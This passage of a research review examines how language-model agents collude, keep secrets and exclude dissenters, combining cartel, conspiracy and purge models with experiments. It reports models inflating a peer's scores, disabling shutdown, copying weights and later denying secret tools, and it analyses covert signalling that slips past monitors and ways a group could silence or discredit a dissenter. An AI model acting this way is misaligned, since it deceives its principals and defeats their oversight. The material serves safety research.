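Similarity here covers jobs, interests and temperament as well as beliefs. In one example prompt, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist and the dissimilar peer is an artist. An agent that trusts the data scientist on a technical question could be judging expertise rather than favouring a similar peer. Across many personas such judgements should partly cancel out, since the dissimilar peer will sometimes be the expert. The prompts also told the agents to answer without reasoning, which may have made them rely more on cues such as a peer's job.

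Hiding the peers' personas largely removed the preference. Telling the agent to judge answers on their correctness, regardless of who gave them, reduced it more than did two elaborate procedures that made the agent consider other perspectives. This suggests that the preference doesn't come from a deep attachment to agents like themselves, which would probably be harder to remove.

### Whom agents follow on Chirper.ai

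The agents in these experiments had to choose among a few candidates, whereas those on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents, could choose among thousands. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that 32,000 of the Chirper.ai agents made between April 2023 and May 2024. The agents have memories and decide for themselves whether to post, search, reply, follow or unfollow.

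Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow others whose posts resembled their own, a tendency called homophily. Some of this may come from exposure rather than preference. Agents can search for posts by keyword, so one that writes about cats will mostly find others that do too. Connected agents also became more alike over the following year, which is consistent with social influence.

It is hard to say whether agents divide more or less than people do, because the results differ by measure. Hashemi and Macy measured assortativity among 1,988 agents with a clear political leaning. Assortativity is 0 if agents connect without regard to group and 1 if they connect only within their own. It was 0.13 for the agents, compared with 0.58 in a human network. Agents that had posted toxic messages were also less separated from the rest than such users were in comparable human networks. On a different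 measure of political polarisation, however, the agents scored 0.78 and people 0.33 to 0.42.

The study describes what happened without establishing why, and it used models from 2023 and 2024. It also provides little evidence about exclusion. An agent can follow like-minded agents without acting against others, and the agents it doesn't follow can still post.

### Loyalty without an outsider

Agents sometimes protect another agent even when there is no rival group. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues asked models to do tasks that would lead to another agent being shut down. In one task, the model grades the other agent's answers, and company policy is to remove any agent that scores below a threshold. The answers are bad enough that honest grading would lead to the agent's removal.

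All eight models tested sometimes protected the peer by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown setting, or copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server. In some conditions this happened up to 99% of the time. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention preserving the peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Some models falsified the scores only when they thought no one was watching.

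The models' memory contained the results of earlier trust games, in which a cooperative peer scored 9.5 out of 10 and an uncooperative one 2.1. The models protected cooperative peers more, but they also protected uncooperative ones. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, by the same team, reports that the default set-up also gave both agents the same family name, for example "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", so loyalty to their own kind is a possible explanation.

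A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly. It also confirmed that good relations increase protection, but the rates varied, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points.

These models broke rules and hid it to benefit a peer. The peer took no part, so they did not collude with it, and they excluded no one. They protected the peer because of its record, not because it shared their beliefs. A group member might therefore also protect a dissenter that has been a good colleague.

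### Social identity or visible norms?

Psychologists often explain Tajfel's result through social identity. People draw part of their self-image from their groups, so favouring the group helps them think well of themselves. Agents trained on human writing may have learned something similar. Chen argues instead that agents copy the group behaviour they have observed, using the label to decide how to treat strangers and making exceptions for individuals whose records they know.

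The scripted histories support Chen's explanation, since an agent attached to its group should not start favouring the other group just because its colleagues do. People often judge a misbehaving insider more harshly than an outsider who did the same thing, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Chen found no sign of this, and several models treated an insider who cheated more leniently than an outsider who did. An audit that Chen cites also gives reason for caution about identity, because most reported collective effects in agent societies disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

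Some of Chen's other results look more like an effect of group identity. In one scenario, two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds while the rest allow it. On 12 of 15 models, the victim then gave much less even to members who had taken no part. When a neutral third group was available, almost every victim gave up three of its ten points to leave. Chen can explain this too, because the rest of the group had shown that it tolerated the abuse. A public reprimand of the two culprits by the rest of the group restored the victim's stated attachment to the group more than an apology or the return of the points did.

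The two readings predict different treatment for the fifth agent on the grant committee, which objects to a project the other four support. Suppose it has often caught real errors, and the shared file shows the committee answering objections politely. If the four have a social identity built around open-source projects, they are likely to turn against the fifth agent despite its record, because its objection marks it as an outsider. If they follow visible norms and reputations instead, they are likely to answer it politely. But if the file showed objectors being ignored repeatedly, following those norms would lead them to ignore this one too, even if none of them minds what it believes.

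Chen's scenarios offer indirect evidence on whether agents favour those who share their beliefs. After a member of the group cheated, nearly all agents on 14 of 15 models gave up a point to disavow it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share that did so fell to 44% on GPT-4.1 and 8% on o3. Agents did not punish members who had moved to another group, which seems inconsistent with strong group loyalty. These scenarios tested reactions to cheating and desertion rather than dissent, and none of the agents had a goal that another could reject.

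Visible norms could also make a purge self-sustaining, because each exclusion adds to the record that later agents read, though a single exclusion might not be enough. When one member of one of Chen's groups generously shared a prize, agents treated that member better but did not change how they treated the group, which suggests that they infer norms from repeated behaviour.

The two readings are harder to separate when agents share an ideology, because its text may state who belongs and who is an enemy. The agents in *Mind Viruses* had such statements in their context, and the agents that proposed voting out another model family in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* had assigned identities in theirs. An agent that follows what it reads and an agent with a real attachment to its group would both act against a dissenter. Removing the text, but keeping the agent's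 record of working with the dissenter, should change the first agent's behaviour much more than the second's.

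## Why a colluding group would exclude a member: the theory

Favouritism and visible norms may explain which member a group turns against, but not what the group gains by excluding it. Three models, of cartels, secrets and purges, help explain that gain. They all describe people or firms, and show what a group would have reason to do under certain assumptions. They are not evidence that any group of AI agents has done it.

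### The temptation to undercut

Sellers of the same product earn more if they all keep its price high. But each could earn still more, for a while, by charging slightly less and taking the others' customers. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work out when this temptation breaks up a cartel.

Suppose n sellers with the same costs share a joint profit π equally in every round. If one of them undercuts the rest, it takes the whole of π once. From the next round on, the others abandon the high price, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for more patient sellers. Keeping to the joint price is then worth

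π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / [n(1 − δ)]

Cheating is worth π, so a seller keeps to the price if π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion can last only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3 (about 0.67) for three sellers and 7/8 for eight. Suppose the joint profit is 120 a round and δ is 0.7. Each of three sellers earns 40 a round, which is worth 40/0.3 = 133 over time, so none of them gains by cheating to take the full 120 now. Each of eight sellers earns only 15 a round, worth 50 over time, and would rather cheat. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each member's share is smaller, so it loses less when collusion ends and gains more by taking the others' shares.

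One can also read δ as the probability that there will be another round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), and the condition is that n sellers must expect at least n rounds. Agents that reprice every hour would lose almost nothing to interest between rounds, so for them the chance that the game ends probably matters more than impatience. If everyone knows which round is the last, collusion should fail in every round. Nobody has a reason to keep to the agreed price in the last round, so nobody can lose anything by cheating in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

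The condition gives a group a motive to shrink even if nobody dissents. At δ = 0.7, three sellers can sustain the joint price but four can't, because four need 0.75. The fourth seller has to leave the market, though, and not only the cartel, since it can still undercut the others if they just stop talking to it. It also has to stay out. Ivaldi and colleagues note that collusion is hard to sustain where new competitors can easily enter, and a principal that starts a replacement agent creates such an entrant.

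### Punishment, and the member that nobody can buy off

The threat of retaliation keeps each seller from cheating. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the threat works only if the cheat would lose more from retaliation than it gained by cheating, and if the others would still want to retaliate once someone has cheated. Going back to ordinary competition easily meets the second condition, since no seller gains by holding a high price alone. But it may not hurt the cheat enough, and it also costs the loyal members their profits.

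Retaliating against only the member that cheated costs the others less than retaliation that affects the whole group. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European court case about shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with the ships of one rival. Removing an agent's access to a shared system would also target a single agent, and would take fewer resources, if the other agents have the permissions to do it.

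The threat of future punishment does little to deter a member that cares little about the future. Ivaldi and colleagues call a firm that makes collusion harder for this reason a "maverick". The other firms can try to keep it in the cartel by giving it a larger share of the profit. A firm with discount factor δ needs a share of at least 1 − δ, because receiving its share every period, which is worth that share divided by 1 − δ, must be worth at least as much as taking the whole profit once.

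In a market with two patient firms (δ = 0.75) and one maverick, the patient firms each need a quarter of the profit, which leaves at most half for the maverick. A maverick with a discount factor of 0.6 needs 40%, which the others can give it. If its discount factor is 0.4, it needs 60%, and no division of the profit satisfies all three firms.

Ivaldi and colleagues conclude only that such a firm can make collusion impossible, but we can use the same numbers to work out what removing it would be worth. Without the maverick, the two patient firms could each have half the profit. Even with a maverick they can buy off, they get only 30% each. So they would gain from removing it whether or not they could buy it off, provided that removal costs little and nobody punishes them for it.

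Like the maverick, a dissenter may be impossible to buy off, but for a different reason. If it objects to the joint price itself, no share of the proceeds would satisfy it. Threatening to end the collusion would not work either, because the dissenter wants it to end.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents. An agent that sells goods for its principal doesn't keep the profit, and it weighs future rounds only as far as its instructions and training lead it to. Nobody can determine its discount factor from its prompt. An agent also needs a memory or a log to punish another agent for its actions in an earlier round.

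Copies of one model may break the more basic assumption that one seller can cheat while the rest hold the price. If three copies see the same situation and respond in the same way, either all of them undercut or none does, and no copy ever takes the full 120. Collusion could then hold even in a single round, without punishment. This is an inference from the model, not a finding, and it weakens as the copies' contexts diverge. The condition on δ determines only when collusion can last. As Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, economic theory explains little about whether sellers will start colluding, and experiments on price-fixing by language models are better evidence on that.

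### How one member changes the odds of secrecy

Collusion that breaks a principal's rules can also end because someone tells the principal. Suppose each of n members independently reports the scheme with probability p. The scheme stays secret only if every one of them keeps quiet, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The following numbers are invented for illustration. If twenty members each report with probability 1%, the scheme stays secret with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If a dissenter who reports with probability 30% joins them, this falls to 0.82 × 0.70, or about 57%. The dissenter's 30% chance of reporting is higher than the roughly 18% chance that at least one of the other twenty reports.

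Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this kind to test claims such as that NASA faked the moon landings. He extended the calculation over time, giving each member a new chance to leak every year. From three scandals that insiders exposed, he estimated each member's chance of leaking at about 4 to 245 in a million per year. Even at the lowest estimate, a conspiracy of about 2,500 people has a 5% chance of exposure within five years. Grimes concludes that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so more by staying small than by recruiting unusually discreet people.

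Grimes's lowest estimate of p comes from the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. It assumes that all 30,000 employees of the US National Security Agency knew about the programme, which makes the real insiders seem more discreet than they were. Grimes deliberately chose figures that make conspiracies look as viable as possible. The figures describe people with careers and families, so we can't use them to estimate p for an AI agent.

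### Before and after the dissenter knows

Leaving the dissenter out works well as long as it hasn't learned of the plan. In the example, the group keeps its 82% chance of secrecy. Including the dissenter would cut that chance by 30%, so if the scheme has value only while secret, the dissenter's help would have to make the scheme at least 43% more valuable to justify including it (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43).

The group may not know which agent is the dissenter. Economists call this problem adverse selection, where one party has private information about its own type and the other must decide whether to deal with it anyway. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the idea to a supervising agent that delegates work to other agents and can't see what they want. Colluding agents face the same problem with their colleagues. A usual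 remedy is screening, which means getting the other party to reveal its type before committing to anything. On the grant committee, one of the four agents that favour open-source projects might ask the fifth whether it thinks the rule on answering objections is necessary. But the question suggests that the asker might be willing to drop the rule, and if the fifth agent dislikes that, it could report the question.

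Once the dissenter knows about the scheme, leaving it out of later messages no longer protects the secret, because it still has what it has read and may have a copy in its notes. If it reports with probability q after the others exclude it, the scheme stays secret with probability 0.82 × (1 − q). If exclusion leaves q at 30%, the group gains nothing. If exclusion provokes the dissenter and raises q to 50%, the chance of secrecy drops to 41%, and the group would have done better not to exclude it.

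At this point the group gains only by silencing the dissenter, which here means making a damaging report less likely. It could stop the dissenter from contacting the principal, erase its records, shut it down or change its mind. It could also discredit the dissenter in advance. If the principal would believe only one report in ten, a 30% chance of a report becomes a 3% chance of exposure, and the chance of keeping the secret recovers to about 79%. In theory, then, a group has a reason to move from mild to severe forms of exclusion as the dissenter learns more.

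Silencing a member has its own risk, because the remaining members can see it happen. Grimes argues that rapidly removing conspirators would probably cause panic and disunity, and so make each of those left more likely to talk. In the illustration, even a small increase can outweigh the benefit of silencing the dissenter. Suppose the twenty silence the dissenter completely, but doing so raises each remaining member's probability of reporting from 1% to 3%. The chance of secrecy is then 0.97²⁰, or 54%, lower than the 57% they had with the dissenter still among them. The break-even point is a rise to about 2.8%.

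Removing a member can't undo the risk that a group has already run, either. Under the formula in Grimes's *Correction* (2016), the cumulative probability of exposure can only rise, though it rises more slowly in a smaller group. That formula replaced his original one, which implied that the probability would eventually fall as members disappeared.

Competition authorities use the same arithmetic against cartels. Under a leniency programme, a firm that reports its own cartel pays a reduced fine or none. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, in *The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels* (2006), argue that paying rewards to individuals, including a firm's employees, can deter collusion more effectively. In the example, a reward that raised p from 1% to 5% for each of twenty members would lower the chance of secrecy from 82% to 36%. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic also discuss possible side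 effects on staff turnover. A firm with something to hide has reason to keep an employee who could collect a reward after leaving. It isn't obvious what reward an AI agent would treat as worth having.

The assumption most likely to fail for agents is that members decide independently whether to report. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) also makes this assumption. Twenty copies of one model that read the same messages may nearly all report or nearly all keep quiet. If they always act alike and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the scheme stays secret 99% of the time, compared with 82% if they act independently. The chance of secrecy then doesn't depend on the number of members, so removing one doesn't change it. Copies might therefore keep secrets better than equally discreet people would. But if the model tends to report, the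 group has no discreet members to rely on.

Agents also leave more records than people do. Grimes counts only leaks from inside the conspiracy, whether deliberate or accidental. But an overseer who reads an agent's log can discover the scheme even if every member keeps quiet, and shutting down the dissenter doesn't delete that log.

### Who would be next?

So far the group has removed a member because that member might cheat or talk. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models purges in which the victim need not have done anything. Each member of a group has some amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's power can permanently eliminate everyone else and divide the benefits of ruling among its members in proportion to their power. Each member wants first to survive and then to get as large a share as possible, so it prefers a smaller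 group as long as it is included. Nobody can make a binding promise not to purge again.

This last assumption protects members. A coalition strong enough to purge the others must also consider whether its own members would then purge one another. A group is stable if no smaller coalition inside it is both strong enough to take over and itself stable.

Suppose the members have nearly equal power, but no two coalitions have exactly the same amount. One can then work upwards from the smallest group:

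- A group of two is unstable, because one member is slightly stronger and eliminates the other.
- In a group of three, any two could eliminate the third. But then the stronger of the two would eliminate the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to join in. Three is stable.
- In a group of four, three members have a majority, and they know that a group of three will last. They eliminate the fourth.
- In a group of five, three members again have a majority and eliminate the other two.
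- A group of six divides into two halves of three, and one half is slightly stronger. It eliminates the other.
- In a group of seven, three members are too few. A majority needs four, five or six members, and groups of those sizes would all shrink to three. Whoever would fall victim to the second purge refuses to support the first. Seven is stable.

In general, if k is a stable size, the next is 2k + 1, the smallest group in which k members can't have a majority. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, the sizes that Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin report for majority rule and relatively equal power.

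Agents with exactly one vote each don't fit this case, because they can tie. If the same reasoning is applied to equal votes, and eliminating a member takes strictly more than half of them, the stable group sizes change to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A group of two is now stable because neither member can outvote the other. A group of three is not, because two members can remove the third, after which neither can remove the other.

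| Starting size | Final size, nearly equal power | Final size, exactly equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 |

A committee of five with equal votes would thus remove one member and stop. If all five votes differed slightly in weight, so that no two coalitions could tie, the committee would remove two. These predictions are hard to rely on because they depend so much on a small detail of the voting rule, but an experimenter could test them by varying the group's size and the vote weights.

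A group may exclude its most powerful member. Suppose four members have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members together have 12 of the 22 units, a majority, and their coalition is stable because no one of them outweighs the other two. They remove the strongest member because any of them who formed a coalition with it could be eliminated afterwards. Among AI agents, the one with the widest permissions might be in the strongest member's position.

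Dissent has no role in this theory. The purge model implies that a committee of five equal agents will exclude one member, but not which one. The other four need some way to agree on whom to exclude, and a known disagreement with one agent might settle the choice. In one sense, that agent would be excluded because it dissented, although the others' motive would be to get larger shares.

### Agents with the same goal, or the same weights

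The purge model assumes that members have something to divide among themselves. Four agents that care only about how much money open-source projects receive have nothing to divide. Removing a like-minded colleague would not get the projects more money, so none of them has to fear being removed next. They would have reason to remove a member only if it stood in the way of the goal.

On the grant committee, the other four agents can outvote the fifth, but it can still obstruct them because the rules require them to answer its written objection and because it can tell the foundation what they are doing. A group with a shared goal therefore has most reason to exclude a dissenter that can block or expose it, and little reason to exclude one that can only vote against it.

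One way to tell the two motives apart is to see when the agents stop removing members. Agents that compete for influence should keep removing members, even ones that agree with them, until the group reaches a stable size, while agents that pursue a shared goal should stop once the dissenters are gone or harmless. Simulations in which agents vote on one another's removal could in principle show which happens.

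Copies of one AI model may also lack the fear of removal. A copy might treat another running copy as an adequate continuation of itself, so it would lose little by being shut down. In the theoretical model, fear of the next purge keeps groups of three and seven together. A copy without that fear has no selfish reason to refuse when the others propose removing a member, so a group of copies would not necessarily be less willing to exclude its members.

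Copies can still have separate interests. Rauba and colleagues argue that economic models of delegation suit language-model agents if the agents have private information and their goals diverge. Copies meet the first condition because each has its own context, which the others can't see in full. For the second, Rauba and colleagues cite simulated settings in which models acted against their principal's wishes after learning they were about to be replaced. This is weaker evidence of conflict between copies, because it concerns conflict between a model and the people in charge of it. But the task alone can put copies in conflict, as when Anthropic's three agents, working on rival versions of one program, disabled one another's accounts.

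A dissenter that is a copy of the other agents has the same weights, so it probably objects because it has read something they haven't, such as the budget page that lists the equipment twice. If the other four read that page, they might well object too. Agents determined to push the grant through would then have a reason to keep the fifth agent's message from their allies as well as from the foundation.

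## How agents begin and keep a collusive agreement

To start colluding, an agent has to find out which other agents are willing without alerting one that might report it. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this in a channel that everyone reads.

### Finding a partner in public

In the experiment, three, five or seven copies of the same model discuss a payment system for a fictitious company. Two of them have secret instructions to find any fellow "schemer", but neither knows how many of the others, if any, share its role. The remaining agents have instructions to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour. In each of up to 15 rounds, every agent posts one public message and can update its private notes. Each schemer gets one private guess at who its partner is, and the pair succeeds if both guess correctly.

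Two schemers guessing at random in a group of N agents would succeed with probability 1/(N − 1)², because each has N − 1 colleagues to choose from. Kaushik and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of model and group size, first without advice on how to signal, then with advice to drop hints that would pass as ordinary work talk.

| Model | Success without advice (3, 5 and 7 agents) | Success with advice (3, 5 and 7 agents) |
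|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70%, 43%, 37% | 93%, 57%, 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 83%, 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 43%, 13%, 3% |
| Random guessing | 25%, 6%, 3% | 25%, 6%, 3% |

Only Gemini beat chance without advice. According to the private notes, Claude often decided against signalling because a monitor might notice, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for its partner to reveal itself. Claude's results with advice show that a model may not try to find an accomplice even when it is able to.

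Successful pairs worked in small steps. One schemer put a cue into the technical discussion, the other picked it up and developed it, and each took the other's response as evidence that it had found its partner. The pairs were hard to catch because no single message had to contain anything improper. Kaushik and colleagues had other models read the channel and rate how suspicious each agent was. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary agents, these monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the Gemini pairs that had succeeded without advice. Describing the usual signalling strategies to the monitors raised this only to between 27% and 54%.

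The ordinary colleagues could have exposed the schemers, but none flagged anyone, so the experiment shows little about how a real dissenter would respond to a hint. The prompts also assigned the schemers their role, and the pair had no scheme to carry out once they had found each other.

### Why a hint is safer than a proposal

Let E be the strength of the evidence that a message gives of a plan to collude. Suppose a willing partner joins once E reaches a level c, and an overseer punishes once E reaches a higher level d. A message then recruits the partner and avoids punishment if

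c ≤ E < d

Kaushik and colleagues studied this gap in a game with four players. Agents B and C start with 40 points each, and each chooses to take points from a passive victim or pass. Taking costs 10 points. If both take, they share 100 of the victim's points and end with 80 each. If only one takes, that agent ends with 30. Before they choose, B sends C a message. The fourth agent's role is to protect the victim. It reads the message but can't see what B does, and it may deduct up to 35 points from B.

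With these payoffs, C doesn't need much evidence that B will take. If C thinks B will take with probability q, taking is worth 80q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 50q to C, and passing is worth 40, so C does better by taking whenever q exceeds 20%.

B has to weigh the chance of recruiting C against the penalty. If C joins with probability u and the overseer deducts x points, B's expected score from taking is 30 + 50u − x. With a direct proposal that is certain to recruit C but draws the full 35-point penalty, B expects 45 points. With a hint that works 90% of the time and draws a 20-point penalty (numbers invented for illustration), B expects 55. Each drop of 10 percentage points in the chance that C joins lowers B's expected score by 5 points, so a hint is better if it reduces the penalty by more than that.

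In the experiment, C took 90 to 100% of the time after a vague message from B, depending on the model, which was almost as often as after a direct proposal. With no message, C took 40 to 56% of the time. The overseers usually understood the hint too, and described it as attempted collusion in 81 to 99% of their explanations. They still deducted less for a hint than for a direct proposal, and those that held back said they did so because B could deny the meaning.

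The models were worse at inventing hints than at using them. When B had to write its own message under observation, Claude produced an indirect invitation in 9 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in one and Gemini in none. Over 50 rounds with feedback on the penalty and on C's choice, Claude and Gemini wrote increasingly vague messages and earned more, while GPT-5.1 gained little.

Suppose one of the four agents on the grant committee wants to mark the fifth agent's objection as answered when it isn't. If it proposes this in the shared file, the fifth agent can forward the proposal to the foundation. If it instead remarks that written replies take a lot of time, a willing colleague can agree and go a little further, while an unwilling one has almost nothing to report. The first agent can also drop the idea if nobody responds. Hinting is therefore a less risky way to find willing colleagues, although a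 dissenter that remembers several such remarks could still report the pattern.

### Accepting a secret advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz separated an agent's decision to accept an offer from what it does afterwards. Besides the secret channel, they offered a secret strategic hint, advice from the game's designer that only the agent and its partner would see. They called both tools unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse without penalty. An agent that accepted chose a partner to invite, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

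| Model | Accepts channel | Accepts strategic hint | Channel alliance forms | Hint alliance forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

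GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every offer, but most of their alliances failed because they kept inviting Claude Sonnet 4.5 (97% and 95% of the time for the strategic hint), which always refused. A single agent can therefore block a scheme that needs its consent. In this experiment, though, the first agent could invite only one partner. A real agent could invite another after a refusal, and the agent that refused would still know about the plan. The games that followed can't show how a colluding pair would treat such an agent, because they used only four small models, all of which accepted every offer.

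Zeng and Rudzicz also tested whether the models refused the tools because they were unfair. When offered useful tools that were open to all players, Qwen2.5-72B accepted every time, so it had been distinguishing fair tools from unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools as well. Both models accepted the unfair tools much more often when a neutral description left out the unfairness but kept the private access. Claude then accepted the channel 100% of the time and the strategic hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%. A model's refusal may depend on being told that the tool is unfair, and a colluding agent has no reason to tell it.

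Some models' answers also depended on the goal they were given. When told to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted the strategic hint 100% of the time, but without that instruction it did so only 14% of the time. It always accepted the channel in both cases. The eight open-weight models gave the same answers with or without the instruction.

Newer models were more selective about offers that disclosed the unfairness. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the strategic hint 68% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hint. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. But when its description was neutral and the prompt did not mention an observer, these three models and GPT-5.5 accepted the channel every time.

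Some agents that accepted a secret tool later denied it. When a questioner could not check the record, Sonnet 5 always denied accepting a secret tool. It often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials don't show that it recognised the secret ones as improper. The two OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones, which looks more like selective concealment.

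Agents that got the channel used it to make promises. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, players normally challenge claims they don't believe. After pairs of agents got the channel, their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and about three-quarters of their messages contained a pact not to challenge each other.

### From learning algorithms to cartels of agents

Research on collusion by software began with programs simpler than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had sellers set prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action earns in each situation. The programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer extended the work to language models in a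 similar market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that both teams interpreted high prices in terms of the threat of a price war.

Later experiments let agents talk. In Anthropic's pricing game, the agents had a private channel. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices. The agent had little need to hint, since all the listeners were sellers that would gain from higher prices. Anthropic does not report how many times it ran the game or what happened to an agent that undercut the others.

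*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. The agents' only stated goal was to maximise profit over eight rounds, and the prompt did not suggest coordinating. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 read the logs and scored each game for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% with Grok 3 Beta to 75% with Grok 4. These percentages depend on the judgement of o3, which was also one of the models in the auction. The prompt also told agents that a separate system handled risk checks, which may have made them less careful about the law.

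Agents can also form a cartel when they run a whole business. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses. They instructed 20 models to run a vending machine for a simulated year and maximise profit. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that three agents in one run formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate.

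How often agents collude varies by model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance may account for some of the difference. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but its rate of coordination emails was more than twice as high even after adjusting for email volume.

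### Do agents punish a member that undercuts?

In another vending experiment by Andon Labs, every agent bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell for at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Because the others had agreed to the $2.15 minimum, it could become the cheapest seller by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin.

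The Bay Street cartel collapsed after one member discovered that another was undercutting it and called this a "declaration of war". The collapse hurt the loyal members as well as the cheat, and the Gazette describes no attempt to shut the cheat out of the market.

The auction messages show agents pressuring members that undercut, but not punishing them. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent complained that a seller's aggressive pricing was hurting all the others, and suggested a minimum of 80. Other agents asked for firmer commitments. *An inquiry into emergent collusion* claims that the agents enforced their price floors, but the messages it quotes are appeals, and it does not measure whether any agent retaliated.

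Some auction agents acted against rivals. When sellers could no longer message each other, a DeepSeek agent arranged a trade with a buyer and told the buyer to "undercut others". This excluded competitors from a sale, but it doesn't seem to have been a response to cheating.

Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round. They then compared the other agent's behavior in the copy and in the original. If both agents charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next round, a response of 1. A seller that only maximizes its current profit would also lower its price somewhat, with a response of about 0.3 to 0.4, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

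Q-learning programs responded to a cheat by cutting their prices 1.3 times as much as it had, and the cheat lost money. Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, with a cut 1.01 times the cheat's. Even GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

Agents talked about retaliation more than they carried it out. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and some models that never punished also mentioned them. Fish and colleagues' evidence, that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's earlier price, can also mislead. Tran and Yu found the same tendency in a model they had told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish anyone.

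High prices and profits don't show whether an agent will respond when a rival undercuts it. Tran and Yu trained a small model with rewards for profit, once against a rival that copied its last price and once against a rival that kept undercutting it. The first version learned to keep its price high but not to respond to cuts, while the second learned to match them. When each version was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But a 10% price cut was profitable against the first version and lost money against the second.

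The punishment was also weak. It made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of the nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other agent matched them. Without help, none of the language models learned to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, because they hardly ever tried one.

These tests had only two sellers and no negotiation, and Tran and Yu did not include the newest models. An agent could respond to a cheater only by changing its own price, so the tests do not show whether agents would expel a cheater if they could.

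Copies of one model might be able to hold a price without punishment because they are similar, but that similarity can also end an agreement. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to one another repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### From profit to ideology

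Hints should also work for agents that share an ideology, because they depend on how much evidence each listener needs, not on money. But a seller can assume that other sellers want higher prices, while an agent with an ideology can't tell from the situation alone who shares it. In the game with the passive victim, Kaushik and colleagues replaced the numbers in the payoffs with general descriptions, and the share of partners that acted on a hint under observation fell from 90% to 42% for Gemini and from 98% to 72% for Claude, though it stayed at 100% for GPT-5.1. This suggests that agents with an ideology may need longer exchanges to find one another, which would give a dissenter more to notice.

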